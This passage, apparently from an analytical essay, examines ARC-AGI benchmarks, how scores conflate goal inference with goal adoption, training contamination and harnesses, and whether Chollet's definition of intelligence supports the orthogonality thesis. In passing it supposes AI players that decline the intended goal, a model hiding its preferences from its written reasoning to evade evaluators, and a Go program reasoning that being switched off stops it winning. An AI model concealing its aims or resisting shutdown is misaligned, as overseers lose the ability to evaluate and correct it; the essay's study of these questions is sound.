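Chollet's hope concerns goal inference, which means working out what outcome somebody wants. He assumes that the system will then produce that outcome. That assumption was reasonable for the solver he had in mind, which would write candidate programs, keep those that fitted the examples and submit the outputs of the best three. Such a solver does nothing else with the rule it infers. A system with other aims could infer the same rule and then decide whether to follow it.

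### The scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 were low for several years. The winners of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score on the private set was 53.5 per cent, achieved with test-time training, in which a model continues to learn during the test from the examples in the tasks it has to solve.

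Soon afterwards OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5 per cent on a separate set of 100 semi-private tasks. ARC Prize had created these tasks for models that run on a company's own servers, where it is harder to keep the tasks secret. The competition's limits on computing did not apply. Pfister and Jud report an estimated cost of $346,000, or $3,460 per task.

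ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its tasks may require applying several rules in sequence or use symbols whose meaning the test-taker must work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of these tasks, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize described these results as competitive with those of earlier leading models.

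Systems can now score about as well as Chollet wanted, but they only partly match what he expected of them. In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation credited ARC-AGI-1 with detecting the arrival of models that could reason, and noted that these models had since produced successful coding tools. It added that they could automate work only in fields where the underlying model had enough knowledge and exact feedback on correctness was available. Chollet had hoped that a few demonstrations would be enough to specify a task, but in practice these systems have also needed someone to build an exact test of success, which can be expensive.

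A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require broad ability either. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. With two attempts at each task, it solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation set, about the same as the 75.7 per cent that a cheaper version of o3 got on the semi-private set. The comparison is rough because Cognizant reported its own result and used public tasks. Still, nobody could expect this model to sort invoices after seeing a few examples. It solved only about 17 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

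### Practice and efficiency

The format gives every test-taker the same few examples of each task, but it does not limit what a system has practised beforehand. Chollet tried to prevent such practice by choosing tasks for which it would be hard to generate new data. But Pfister and Jud report that some teams in the 2024 competition trained their systems on large numbers of artificial ARC tasks. Teams could also run a system on the private set several hundred times and adjust it to improve the score.

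The ARC Prize Foundation describes how this could work on a much larger scale. A developer uses a model to generate and solve tasks like those in ARC, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this process can produce millions of tasks. ARC-style tasks have exact answers, which makes both scoring the benchmark and checking these solutions easy. Keeping the official test tasks private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but after enough training almost any new task will resemble one the model was trained on.

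The Foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. One clue came from its testing of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as arrays of numbers, with a prompt that didn't mention ARC or the colours the numbers stand for. In its reasoning, the model still identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

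The pairing of numbers with colours is arbitrary, so the model's training data very probably included ARC material. The pairing is weaker evidence that the model was trained on huge numbers of similar tasks, since it could have learned the pairing from public code or discussion of ARC. The Foundation offers the episode as only "one bit of evidence". Records of the training data would be much better evidence.

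If such practice took place, a score no longer measures how efficiently a system learns. A system that had never seen a coloured grid could get the same score as one that had practised on a million similar puzzles, though the first would, other things being equal, be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also plots performance against cost per task as a key measure of efficiency, but that cost does not show how much the system practised beforehand.

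Chollet's formula might rank a small specialised model above a large language model that needed vastly more data to reach the same score, if the scope contained only ARC puzzles. A broader scope could easily reverse the order. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training such a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, aiming to learn as much as possible from little data. Vakde chose ARC partly because every concept needed for the public evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks.

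Practice can also help a system guess what the designer meant. Suppose ARC's designers ask for the largest object more often than the leftmost one. A system that has seen thousands of their puzzles could then choose the longest bar in the invented puzzle and usually be right, though nothing in the three examples favours that choice. Knowing the designers' habits would make the system better at doing what people want, as Chollet hoped an ARC solver would be, but it would also make the test a poorer measure of how well the system learns from a few examples.

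The Foundation now says that private test tasks should differ in kind from anything public. The Decoder reported that Chollet has also banned specially built harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test) from the Foundation's later games if they "contain knowledge about the benchmark format". But the ban doesn't affect what a model itself learned in training.

### Whether ARC is too narrow

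Pfister and Jud work at Lab42, the institute that ran the ARC competitions in 2022 and 2023. They argue that ARC is too narrow to measure general intelligence, even without the problem of practice. Every task has the same basic structure: the solver chooses a few operations from a small set and combines them. Solvers can check a combination against the examples before submitting an answer, so with enough computing power they can try an enormous number of combinations. Pfister and Jud think o3 got its high score mainly this way. They base this on Chollet's explanation of why o3 cost so much to run, and do not test o3 themselves.

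They contrast this with ordinary life, where people often get only one try. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a mistake at the wheel can cause a serious accident. People also have to decide how to frame a problem before they can solve it, whereas ARC's format already provides the framing. A traveller, for example, has to realise that cost and time matter before comparing routes.

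These are good reasons to doubt that success at ARC carries over to other problems, but Pfister and Jud overstate what trial and error can do. They say that a rule is correct exactly when it gives the right output for every example. In the bar puzzle, three rules pass that test, and the designer meant at most one of them. So where tasks are ambiguous, a high score requires a way to choose between rules as well as the computing power to find them.

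Pfister and Jud propose a different benchmark that would measure how efficiently a system achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little prior knowledge. A system might have to use a robot to build housing on a simulated Mars, produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a universe with four dimensions, or beat people at a strategy game. The system would never face the same world twice. Pfister and Jud see no need to restrict the tests to human tasks, because any goal will do if the evaluator can measure how far the system achieves it. Their proposal is an outline that does not settle how to measure efficiency or diversity, or how to weigh one against the other. The benchmark would test a much wider range of goals than ARC does, but the evaluator would still supply all of them, and the system would not have to infer them from examples.

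ARC Prize accepts part of this criticism. After o3's result, Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and described it as a research tool for drawing attention to unsolved problems. ARC-AGI-2 still kept the grids. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that even its newer games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", and that a near-perfect score on them would not prove that a system is AGI. It regards each benchmark as one in a series that has to change as AI improves. The games do address the complaint about trial and error, because a player that needs more actions to finish a level gets a lower score.

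## Unstated goals in ARC-AGI-3

Unlike an ARC puzzle, an ARC-AGI-3 game gives the player no solved examples to study. The player sees a coloured grid, has a handful of possible actions, and must work out everything else, including what counts as winning, by trying things and watching what happens. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no stated goals", but each level does have a goal, which a designer wrote into the game and kept from the player.

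### The games

The grid is 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last move, or select a cell. The player then sees the new grid, sometimes after a short animation.

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to build 135 of these games. It published 25 as a demonstration, keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and reserves another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and were designed to differ in kind from the public ones. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

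The designers left out most of the clues that would help an experienced video-game player guess the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things such as keys, and they don't use conventions such as green for "go". The public sees only a four-character code for each game, because a title could also reveal the goal. Players can rely on the same kind of Core Knowledge as in ARC, including the assumption that some objects act with intent.

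To check that each game is new, the Foundation uses a test that resembles Chollet's relative complexity. It regards two games as insufficiently distinct if one program can solve both and is at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. The Foundation also uses automated players that press keys at random to check how often a level can be won by luck, and its limit is one win in 10,000 tries. Tutorials can be easier to win this way. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

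### Inferring a goal, adopting it and originating one

The ARC Prize Foundation says the ARC-AGI-3 games test exploration, modelling, planning and "goal-setting", which it describes as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". The player has to decide what to aim for, based on "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues".

A goal can come from an intrinsic drive or from cues in the environment. A child alone with a chess set might build a tower from the pieces because she likes towers, while another child might watch strangers play and work out that each is trying to trap the other's king. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for inferring a goal from cues, as the second child did, but not for pursuing a goal of one's own.

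The official prompt also leaves little need for an intrinsic drive, because it gives the model the goal of winning. It is published with the benchmark and begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains how to submit an action and what carries over to the next turn. The model still has to find out what winning consists of.

It helps to separate three things that "goal-setting" could mean:

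- **Goal inference** is working out from evidence which outcome a task or designer rewards.
- **Goal adoption** is taking an inferred outcome as one's own aim.
- **Goal origination** is coming to have an aim that no task or designer supplied.

A tourist who works out the point of cricket from the stands has inferred a goal without adopting it. If she then joins a team and tries to score runs, she has adopted it. The child with the tower originated a goal. The main features of ARC-AGI-3 bear on these abilities in different ways:

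| Design feature | Bearing on the player's goals |
|---|---|
| The game hides its win condition | Tests goal inference |
| The prompt gives winning as the goal | Requests adoption before play begins |
| Only completed levels earn points | Gives no credit for a goal the player originates |
| Extra actions lower the score | Rewards fast inference and good planning, and penalises anything the player does for its own sake |

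ARC Prize later revised the prompt to invite the model to carry context forward and to clarify which action the game will execute, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Neither purpose concerns the goal.

ARC Prize has also changed its name for the ability. In 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation listed "Goal Acquisition" among the things its interactive games would test, along with "Alignment", which it did not explain. By September 2026, ARC Prize was describing goal-setting as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards", meaning that signs of success are rare. This describes the games better because it doesn't mention an intrinsic drive.

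Players do set some goals for themselves. Someone who decides to find out what the fourth key does has a goal that isn't in the prompt. But this goal is instrumental, and any player who wants to win and doesn't know the controls has a reason to adopt it. "Goal-setting" is a fair name for choosing such intermediate goals, but it is misleading if it suggests that the games test whether a system has final goals of its own.

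Developers can also build something that looks like an intrinsic drive into a program. StochasticGoose, by Tufa Labs, won a preview competition in 2025 with a score of 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It used a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. Its developers designed it this way to help it win, though an observer might call the program curious.

The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the states it had seen and scored 6.71 per cent. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, both programs explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance. Such a program can complete a level while inferring almost nothing about the designer's goal, so a win is imperfect evidence of goal inference.

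Goal origination would be difficult to score. An experimenter could remove the win condition, say nothing about winning and watch what a system does. But if the experimenter awarded points for, say, the beauty of the patterns on the grid, the experimenter's taste would become a hidden criterion, and a system could earn points by inferring it. The experimenter would learn more about the system's own aims by watching it than by scoring it.

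### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game. Each key press, undo or selection of a cell counts. Thinking doesn't, though ARC Prize reports separately what each run cost. For each completed level, the score is

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a player who also takes 10 earns 100 per cent, one who takes 20 earns 25 per cent, and one who takes 100 earns 1 per cent. Without the square, the player who took 20 would earn 50 per cent, which the ARC Prize Foundation considers too generous. To save money, the Foundation's official tests stop a model at five times the human figure, or 50 actions here, so a model that finishes within the limit earns at least 4 per cent.

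Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. A player who completes the first three levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent. The Foundation uses five levels in its examples, but its games have at least six, and in a six-level game the same player would score 6 / 21, or about 29 per cent. The final score is the average over all games.

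A player who beats the human figure can earn more than 100 per cent on a level and so make up for a weaker one. The text of the Foundation's paper gives a maximum of 115 per cent, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows about 132 per cent. ARC Prize's current guide, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, gives the maximum for a level as 115 per cent.

The difference can change a game's score. Suppose a player takes half as many actions as people on the first four levels of a five-level game and twice as many on the last. If each level's score is capped at 115 per cent, the game score is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 85 per cent. The printed formula would give 96.5 per cent. In either case, no game can score above 100 per cent.

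The human figure is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this after finding that an unlucky early choice in at least one level could make the lowest possible count unreachable. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that this change and the higher limit for each level together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

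### Two players who score zero

Imagine a game in which the player moves a white square that leaves a trail. The grid has two yellow squares and an empty bar along the bottom. The level ends when the trail encloses both yellow squares.

One player, Seeker, wants to win. It tries every key, sees that it leaves a trail, and bumps into the yellow squares from all sides. It runs out of actions without ever enclosing one.

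Another player, Painter, happens to draw a loop around one of the yellow squares. The square turns blue and the bar fills halfway. Painter correctly concludes that a loop around the other square will end the level. But Painter prefers drawing patterns to winning, so it spends its remaining actions drawing spirals.

Both players score zero, Seeker because it failed to infer the goal and Painter because it declined to adopt it. Nobody could tell from the scores which player was unable to win and which didn't want to.

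The same problem can affect scores above zero. If the human figure is 10 actions, Painter might draw for 10 actions, then win in another 10 and score 25 per cent. A slower player that wanted to win throughout, but needed 20 actions to understand the game and win, would also score 25 per cent.

Two further experiments could distinguish Seeker from Painter. In the first, an experimenter would tell both the win condition. Painter would go on drawing. If Seeker then won, its difficulty had been inferring the win condition. In the second, the experimenter would offer a larger canvas for every completed level. This would give Painter a reason to win but wouldn't help Seeker work out how. The offer works only if the experimenter already has some idea of what Painter wants.

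ARC Prize can also replay each action next to the model's reasoning, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 such replays and reasoning traces. If Painter wrote that one more loop would end the level and then drew a spiral, a reader would have good evidence that Painter was unwilling to end it. This holds only if Painter's written reasoning is complete and honest, and a player with a reason to hide its preferences could leave them out.

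A high score is less ambiguous. A player that wins nearly every level in few actions must have been able to do so and, at least during the test, willing to. But the score doesn't show why the player was willing, since Painter would get full marks if it wanted the larger canvas enough.

Chollet's 2019 definition does not avoid the problem if no training stops Painter from drawing. The definition concerns the skill a system can reach, and Painter can win in the sense that it would win if it tried. But the formula requires that some course of training on the task would end with Painter producing a winning program. Otherwise the game adds nothing to Painter's measured intelligence, just as chess adds nothing for a pupil who won't play without candy.

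Another term in Chollet's formalism, H(Sol | IS), does distinguish the two players. It is the information that the system still lacks for a solution. It falls once Painter has worked out the win condition, because much of the solution is then in Painter's memory, but it falls much less for Seeker. In principle, an evaluator could therefore measure what a system has learned without asking it to use that knowledge.

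However, Chollet's formula includes this quantity only for training that ends in success. Adding "if the system tried" to the definition's wording would therefore avoid the problem, but the formula does not include that condition. ARC-AGI-3 also has no equivalent of H(Sol | IS), since it counts only actions and completed levels.

### How people did

More than 450 members of the public tested the games in San Francisco, usually about ten to a game. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people independently completed every level on their first try. ARC Prize gave participants the same "system prompt" as the models and told both which actions were available. Participants also received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. The $5 gave them a reason to try to win, as candy did for MacIntyre's chess pupil.

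ARC Prize's claim that humans "score 100%" means that at least two people solved each game. A typical person could not expect to solve them all. ARC Prize published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of these, or about 42 per cent, ended with every level complete. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, compared with two of the 14 who tried bp35. The public games are the easier ones, so the private set is probably harder for people too.

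Some human scores raise the same question as Seeker and Painter's. In the game ka59, three of the ten players did not complete a single level, and their scores don't show whether they were confused or bored. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that unsuccessful attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones, although people had about 20 minutes for each game. Many of those who failed therefore probably gave up, perhaps because they saw no way forward or because another game seemed an easier way to earn money.

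The Foundation excluded some sessions because the participants had made little effort. They moved quickly from game to game, often dropping hard ones to attempt more easy ones. The Foundation thinks they had misunderstood the payments. But each solved game paid a flat $5, so it made financial sense to abandon a hard game for an easy one. These participants may have understood the payments and, like the chess pupil who cheats for candy, done what earned them the reward.

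It was reasonable to exclude these sessions from a study of what people can do. But doing so meant the Foundation had to judge from people's behaviour how hard they were trying, because their scores could not show it. A model that wandered off in the same way would simply get a low score.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

Models did very badly at first. The ARC Prize Foundation lists these scores on the semi-private games at the benchmark's release in March 2026:

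| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | xAI | 0.10% |

The next models did little better. ARC Prize reported scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5 per cent, in a test that ARC Prize says cost more than $10,000. On 24 July 2026, ARC Prize reported 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness.

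The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between a model's actions. With the Standard harness, the model chooses what to write in notes that carry over to later turns. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

OpenAI had argued over the summer that this kind of memory mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could retain its reasoning and compact old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model lost its reasoning after every action in the official test at that time and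 scored 7.8 per cent on the benchmark. ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings so that it could compare models fairly.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. The Standard harness compares models through the same simple interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built. A fair comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore uses their Standard scores, 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the older model's 7.8.

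Memory made more difference to Astra than extra reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2 per cent with the Standard harness and 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which is 34 points above the best Standard score at any setting. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000 for Standard.

This adds forgetting to the possible reasons for a low score. The Provider Adapter changed what Astra could retain, and there is no obvious reason it would have made Astra more inclined to pursue a win. A player that finds the win condition on one turn and later forgets it may do no better than Seeker.

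The ARC Prize Foundation saw an even larger jump with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored zero on a variant of the game tr87 without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. The harness lets a model use Python code to search its history of moves. On bp35, the model scored zero with and without the harness. The Foundation treats the Duke result as evidence of human help, because researchers had designed the harness with similar games in mind. The result still shows that the model could do more on tr87 than its original score of zero suggested.

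At its maximum reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra also took fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. It now finds that leading models either fail to work out a game or play it about as efficiently as people. Exploratory moves count as actions, so Astra must have worked out most win conditions from little evidence.

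Astra's notes support the same conclusion. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded object positions, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans in a compact shorthand of its own. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For tu93, a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols, then compared its predictions with what happened. The human participants had no such tools, so the results of this test are not comparable with theirs.

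As with the earlier puzzles, readers can't tell from the scores alone whether a model was trained on similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to discount systems that developers have trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, but it cannot inspect everything that went into a commercial model such as Astra.

Astra's result is strong evidence that it can infer goals in small, artificial worlds, and it shows that Astra will pursue a win condition when asked to win. A simple next experiment would be to remove "Your goal is to win" from the prompt. If Astra still won, it might be because it wanted to, or because it had learned in training that people who present a game usually want the player to win.

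Models can hardly improve on 99.9 per cent, though there is still room above 62.7. The open competition accepts entries until 2 November 2026, and teams have to publish their solutions to receive a prize. ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December. For later benchmarks, it is considering how to test "open-ended innovation", which ARC-AGI-3 leaves out because its games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals".

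## Whether the definition supports the orthogonality thesis

Chollet's formula ranks learners without mentioning what they want. It is therefore tempting to conclude that intelligence and final goals are independent, as the orthogonality thesis claims. The argument would go like this:

1. Intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency.
2. A system can acquire skill efficiently whatever the scoring function rewards.
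3. The scoring function stands for the system's goal.
4. So high intelligence can go with any final goal.

This argument is a reconstruction. Chollet presents his definition as a guide for AI research, not as a theory of what goals machines will have. But Armstrong published a similar argument in 2013, six years before Chollet's paper. Armstrong prefers the term "efficiency" to "intelligence", and defines it as the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. He points out that a designer can turn any measurable goal into a signal that rewards an agent for achieving it. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is in theory about as good at collecting reward as any agent could be, and it works with any reward signal the designer chooses. In theory, then, an extremely efficient agent could have any measurable goal.

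No real computer could run AIXI. Armstrong therefore imagines giving an agent like AIXI the job of designing a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the design works, the smaller machine is possible even though its designer is not. Someone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to believe that, for some goals, this designer would fail, a human society with a million years and enormous resources would also fail, and no course of training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with such a goal. These implications make the denial seem harder to accept, but they add no independent evidence, because they all follow from the claim that no such agent can exist.

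Chollet's definition does little to strengthen Armstrong's case, because it gives no separate reason to think that efficiency is unrelated to goals.

### What a definition can settle

Chollet denies that his is the "one true" definition of intelligence. Even if everyone adopted it, that would not tell us which minds are possible. A critic could define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency plus concern for others, and it would follow that no intelligent machine would kill people to make paperclips. This would not show that such a machine is impossible, only that it wouldn't count as intelligent under that definition. For the same reason, Chollet's definition can't prove that such a machine is possible.

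The choice of words does affect what people find plausible. Armstrong observes that it sounds reasonable to say that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous to say that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. Both sentences could describe the same machines, which suggests that much of the first one's appeal comes from the word "rational". However, an opponent could reply that they never meant efficiency by rationality.

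A definition can at least challenge some people's view that a system with terrible goals could not count as intelligent, because good judgement about goals is part of what the word means. In a note on a draft of his paper, Armstrong said he wanted to make people who expect a clever AI to work out the right morality argue for that view instead of assuming it. Chollet's definition helps with this because it describes one kind of intelligence precisely enough for researchers to design tests around it, without mentioning good goals. Anyone who says that intelligence must include good goals now has to explain what the description leaves out.

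The definition therefore helps only the weakest version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim about what is possible. It does so by answering one objection based on the meaning of "intelligence".

### Intelligence that questions its goals

Chollet's definition arguably leaves out the ability to reflect on goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. They also accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, but in the sense of general intelligence. They then ask whether a single meaning of "intelligence" would work for both claims.

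If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, then a machine that greatly exceeded people at nearly everything should be able to reconsider its goals, since people can do so, sometimes on ethical grounds. Müller and Cannon think even someone brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal and decide against it.

Suppose instead that it means instrumental intelligence. Programs play Go and chess far better than people, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to go outside the "frame" of the game and take into account, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. People change frames easily. An adult playing chess with a young child may lose on purpose so that they both enjoy it, or stop playing to deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon compare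 a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its frame as far as the general does, they see no reason why it couldn't also consider its own goals.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program. Under the usual argument for existential risk, the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They say the line between such thoughts seems arbitrary.

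The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligent machine could consider both thoughts, but being able to consider a statement is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude, falsely, that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe it.

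Like Bostrom, Häggström thinks that an agent usually has reason to keep its final goal, even after reflecting on it. A paperclip-maker that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. He allows for exceptions, such as a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

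The philosophers Helena Ward and Jen Semler, with a co-author, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a paperclip-maker that drifted into caring about ecosystems would not have made a mistake in reasoning, and Häggström could not count on intelligence alone to keep the machine's goal fixed. But this would not be enough to support Müller and Cannon's argument, because the goal might also drift towards something worse.

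Häggström concedes that his reply fails if three contested claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but admits that his argument against it is partly circular, because he assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips. Even if all three claims were true, humans might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a machine that followed it might convert human bodies into something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

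Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument for existential risk. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on goals has nothing to discover. They say that anyone who relies on this assumption should state it openly and defend it. The second is that a machine could see what is right and have no motivation to do it. They doubt that this is possible, and add that assuming it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

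Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals, but reflection often doesn't change those goals. A mother may think hard about whether she ought to love her own children more than other people's, and still love her own more. Reflection by clever people doesn't reliably lead to good goals either. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, illustrates the hopeful view with Einstein and his fellow physicists, who recognised that Nazi ideology was immoral. Armstrong's examples of scientists who behaved badly include Philipp Lenard, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics and became an ardent Nazi. A few famous scientists can't show how intelligence and morality are related in general, but Lenard's case shows that brilliance at physics doesn't guarantee moral insight.

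Others treat the questioning of goals as separate from intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) assigns it to wisdom, defining intelligence as the ability to optimise for a given goal and wisdom as the ability to judge whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. It separates the two partly because the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This reason is unlikely to persuade Müller and Cannon, who doubt that the thesis holds for general intelligence. *Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* takes a position in between, arguing that any agent pursuing a goal will come to make value judgements about the intermediate steps but can still take the final goal for granted.

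Müller and Cannon doubt that any notion of intelligence is both general enough to make a machine dangerous and instrumental enough to leave out ethical reflection. Chollet's notion is a candidate for meeting both conditions. He wants systems that can handle situations their creators did not plan for and that people can put to new uses, which takes some ability to change how they frame a problem. But each task comes with a scoring function, and a system earns no credit under the formula for asking whether that function is a good one. Even if an evaluator added a task that rewarded wise reflection on goals, a system could get full marks by working out what the evaluator considers wise.

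Chollet's definition of intelligence neither requires nor excludes reflection on goals. Müller and Cannon could accept his measure and still expect any machine that scored well over a broad enough scope to reconsider its goals. The definition cannot refute that expectation, because it is a prediction about machines.

### The longest route

The argument also assumes that a system can learn efficiently whatever the scoring function rewards. Chollet's route-finding example seems to count against this. If four towns sit at the corners of a square with one-kilometre sides, the shortest round trip follows the edges and is 4 kilometres long, while the longest crosses the middle twice and is about 4.8 kilometres long. Anyone can find both by checking every route. When there are somewhat more towns, people still find short routes very well by relying on how the map looks, an ability Chollet connects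 with the navigation that humans evolved to do. But when the goal is the longest route, people do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining town.

However, the assumption could mean either that one system can learn efficiently under every scoring function, or that for every scoring function there could be some system that learns efficiently under it. The route example counts against the first reading, as does the No Free Lunch theorem. The orthogonality thesis needs only the second, applied to goals, so that for each goal some possible agent is good at pursuing it. The farthest-town program already beats people at long routes. It learns nothing, so it is not intelligent in Chollet's sense, but nothing in the example suggests that a learner suited to long routes is impossible.

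The example also concerns skill, whereas Chollet's measure concerns how much information a system needs to become skilful. The difference matters because his formula counts inborn knowledge against the learner. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shortest solution to each task is 100 bits long. People are born with 80 of those bits for short routes and 10 for long ones, and they get the rest from training without repetition. In both cases, the simplest program that fits the training contains half of the bits people were not born with.

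| | Bits from birth | Bits missing | Generalization difficulty | Priors + experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short routes | 80 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Long routes | 10 | 90 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

Someone who reached the same threshold on both tasks would get more than four times as much credit for the long routes, because they started with so little skill at them, but would get no credit for the long routes if they never reached the threshold there. People's poor performance therefore doesn't show how efficiently they learn the task. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much practice people need.

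*Orthogonality Is Expensive* summarises an argument by a writer called Beren that full generality takes too many resources to build, because a system can handle recurring patterns with fewer resources if it specialises in them. A design that works equally well with any goal is therefore one extreme in a range of compromises. This is a good reason not to expect engineers to build a mind that can be given any goal. The argument has less force against a machine built for one strange goal, such as making paperclips, because it doesn't need to be good at pursuing any other.

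*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* claims to refute the thesis by arguing that intelligence depends on embodiment. Its example is AIXI, which can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on the universal Turing machine that interprets its programs. Gurevich makes a similar objection to Chollet's formula, that the difficulty of a task can change with the programming language. These are good reasons not to treat intelligence as a property of software alone. But the thesis, as a claim about what is possible, still holds if for every goal there is some combination of software and machine that can pursue it well. To refute it, a critic would have to find a goal for which there is no such combination.

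Chollet also limits his scope to tasks that matter to people, and adds that we wouldn't perceive a system as intelligent if its scope had nothing in common with ours. His definition therefore doesn't support claims about learning under every conceivable scoring function. If the scoring function is the system's goal, this leaves a serious gap in the argument from his definition to the orthogonality thesis, which covers goals that no human has ever had.

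### One final goal, many tasks

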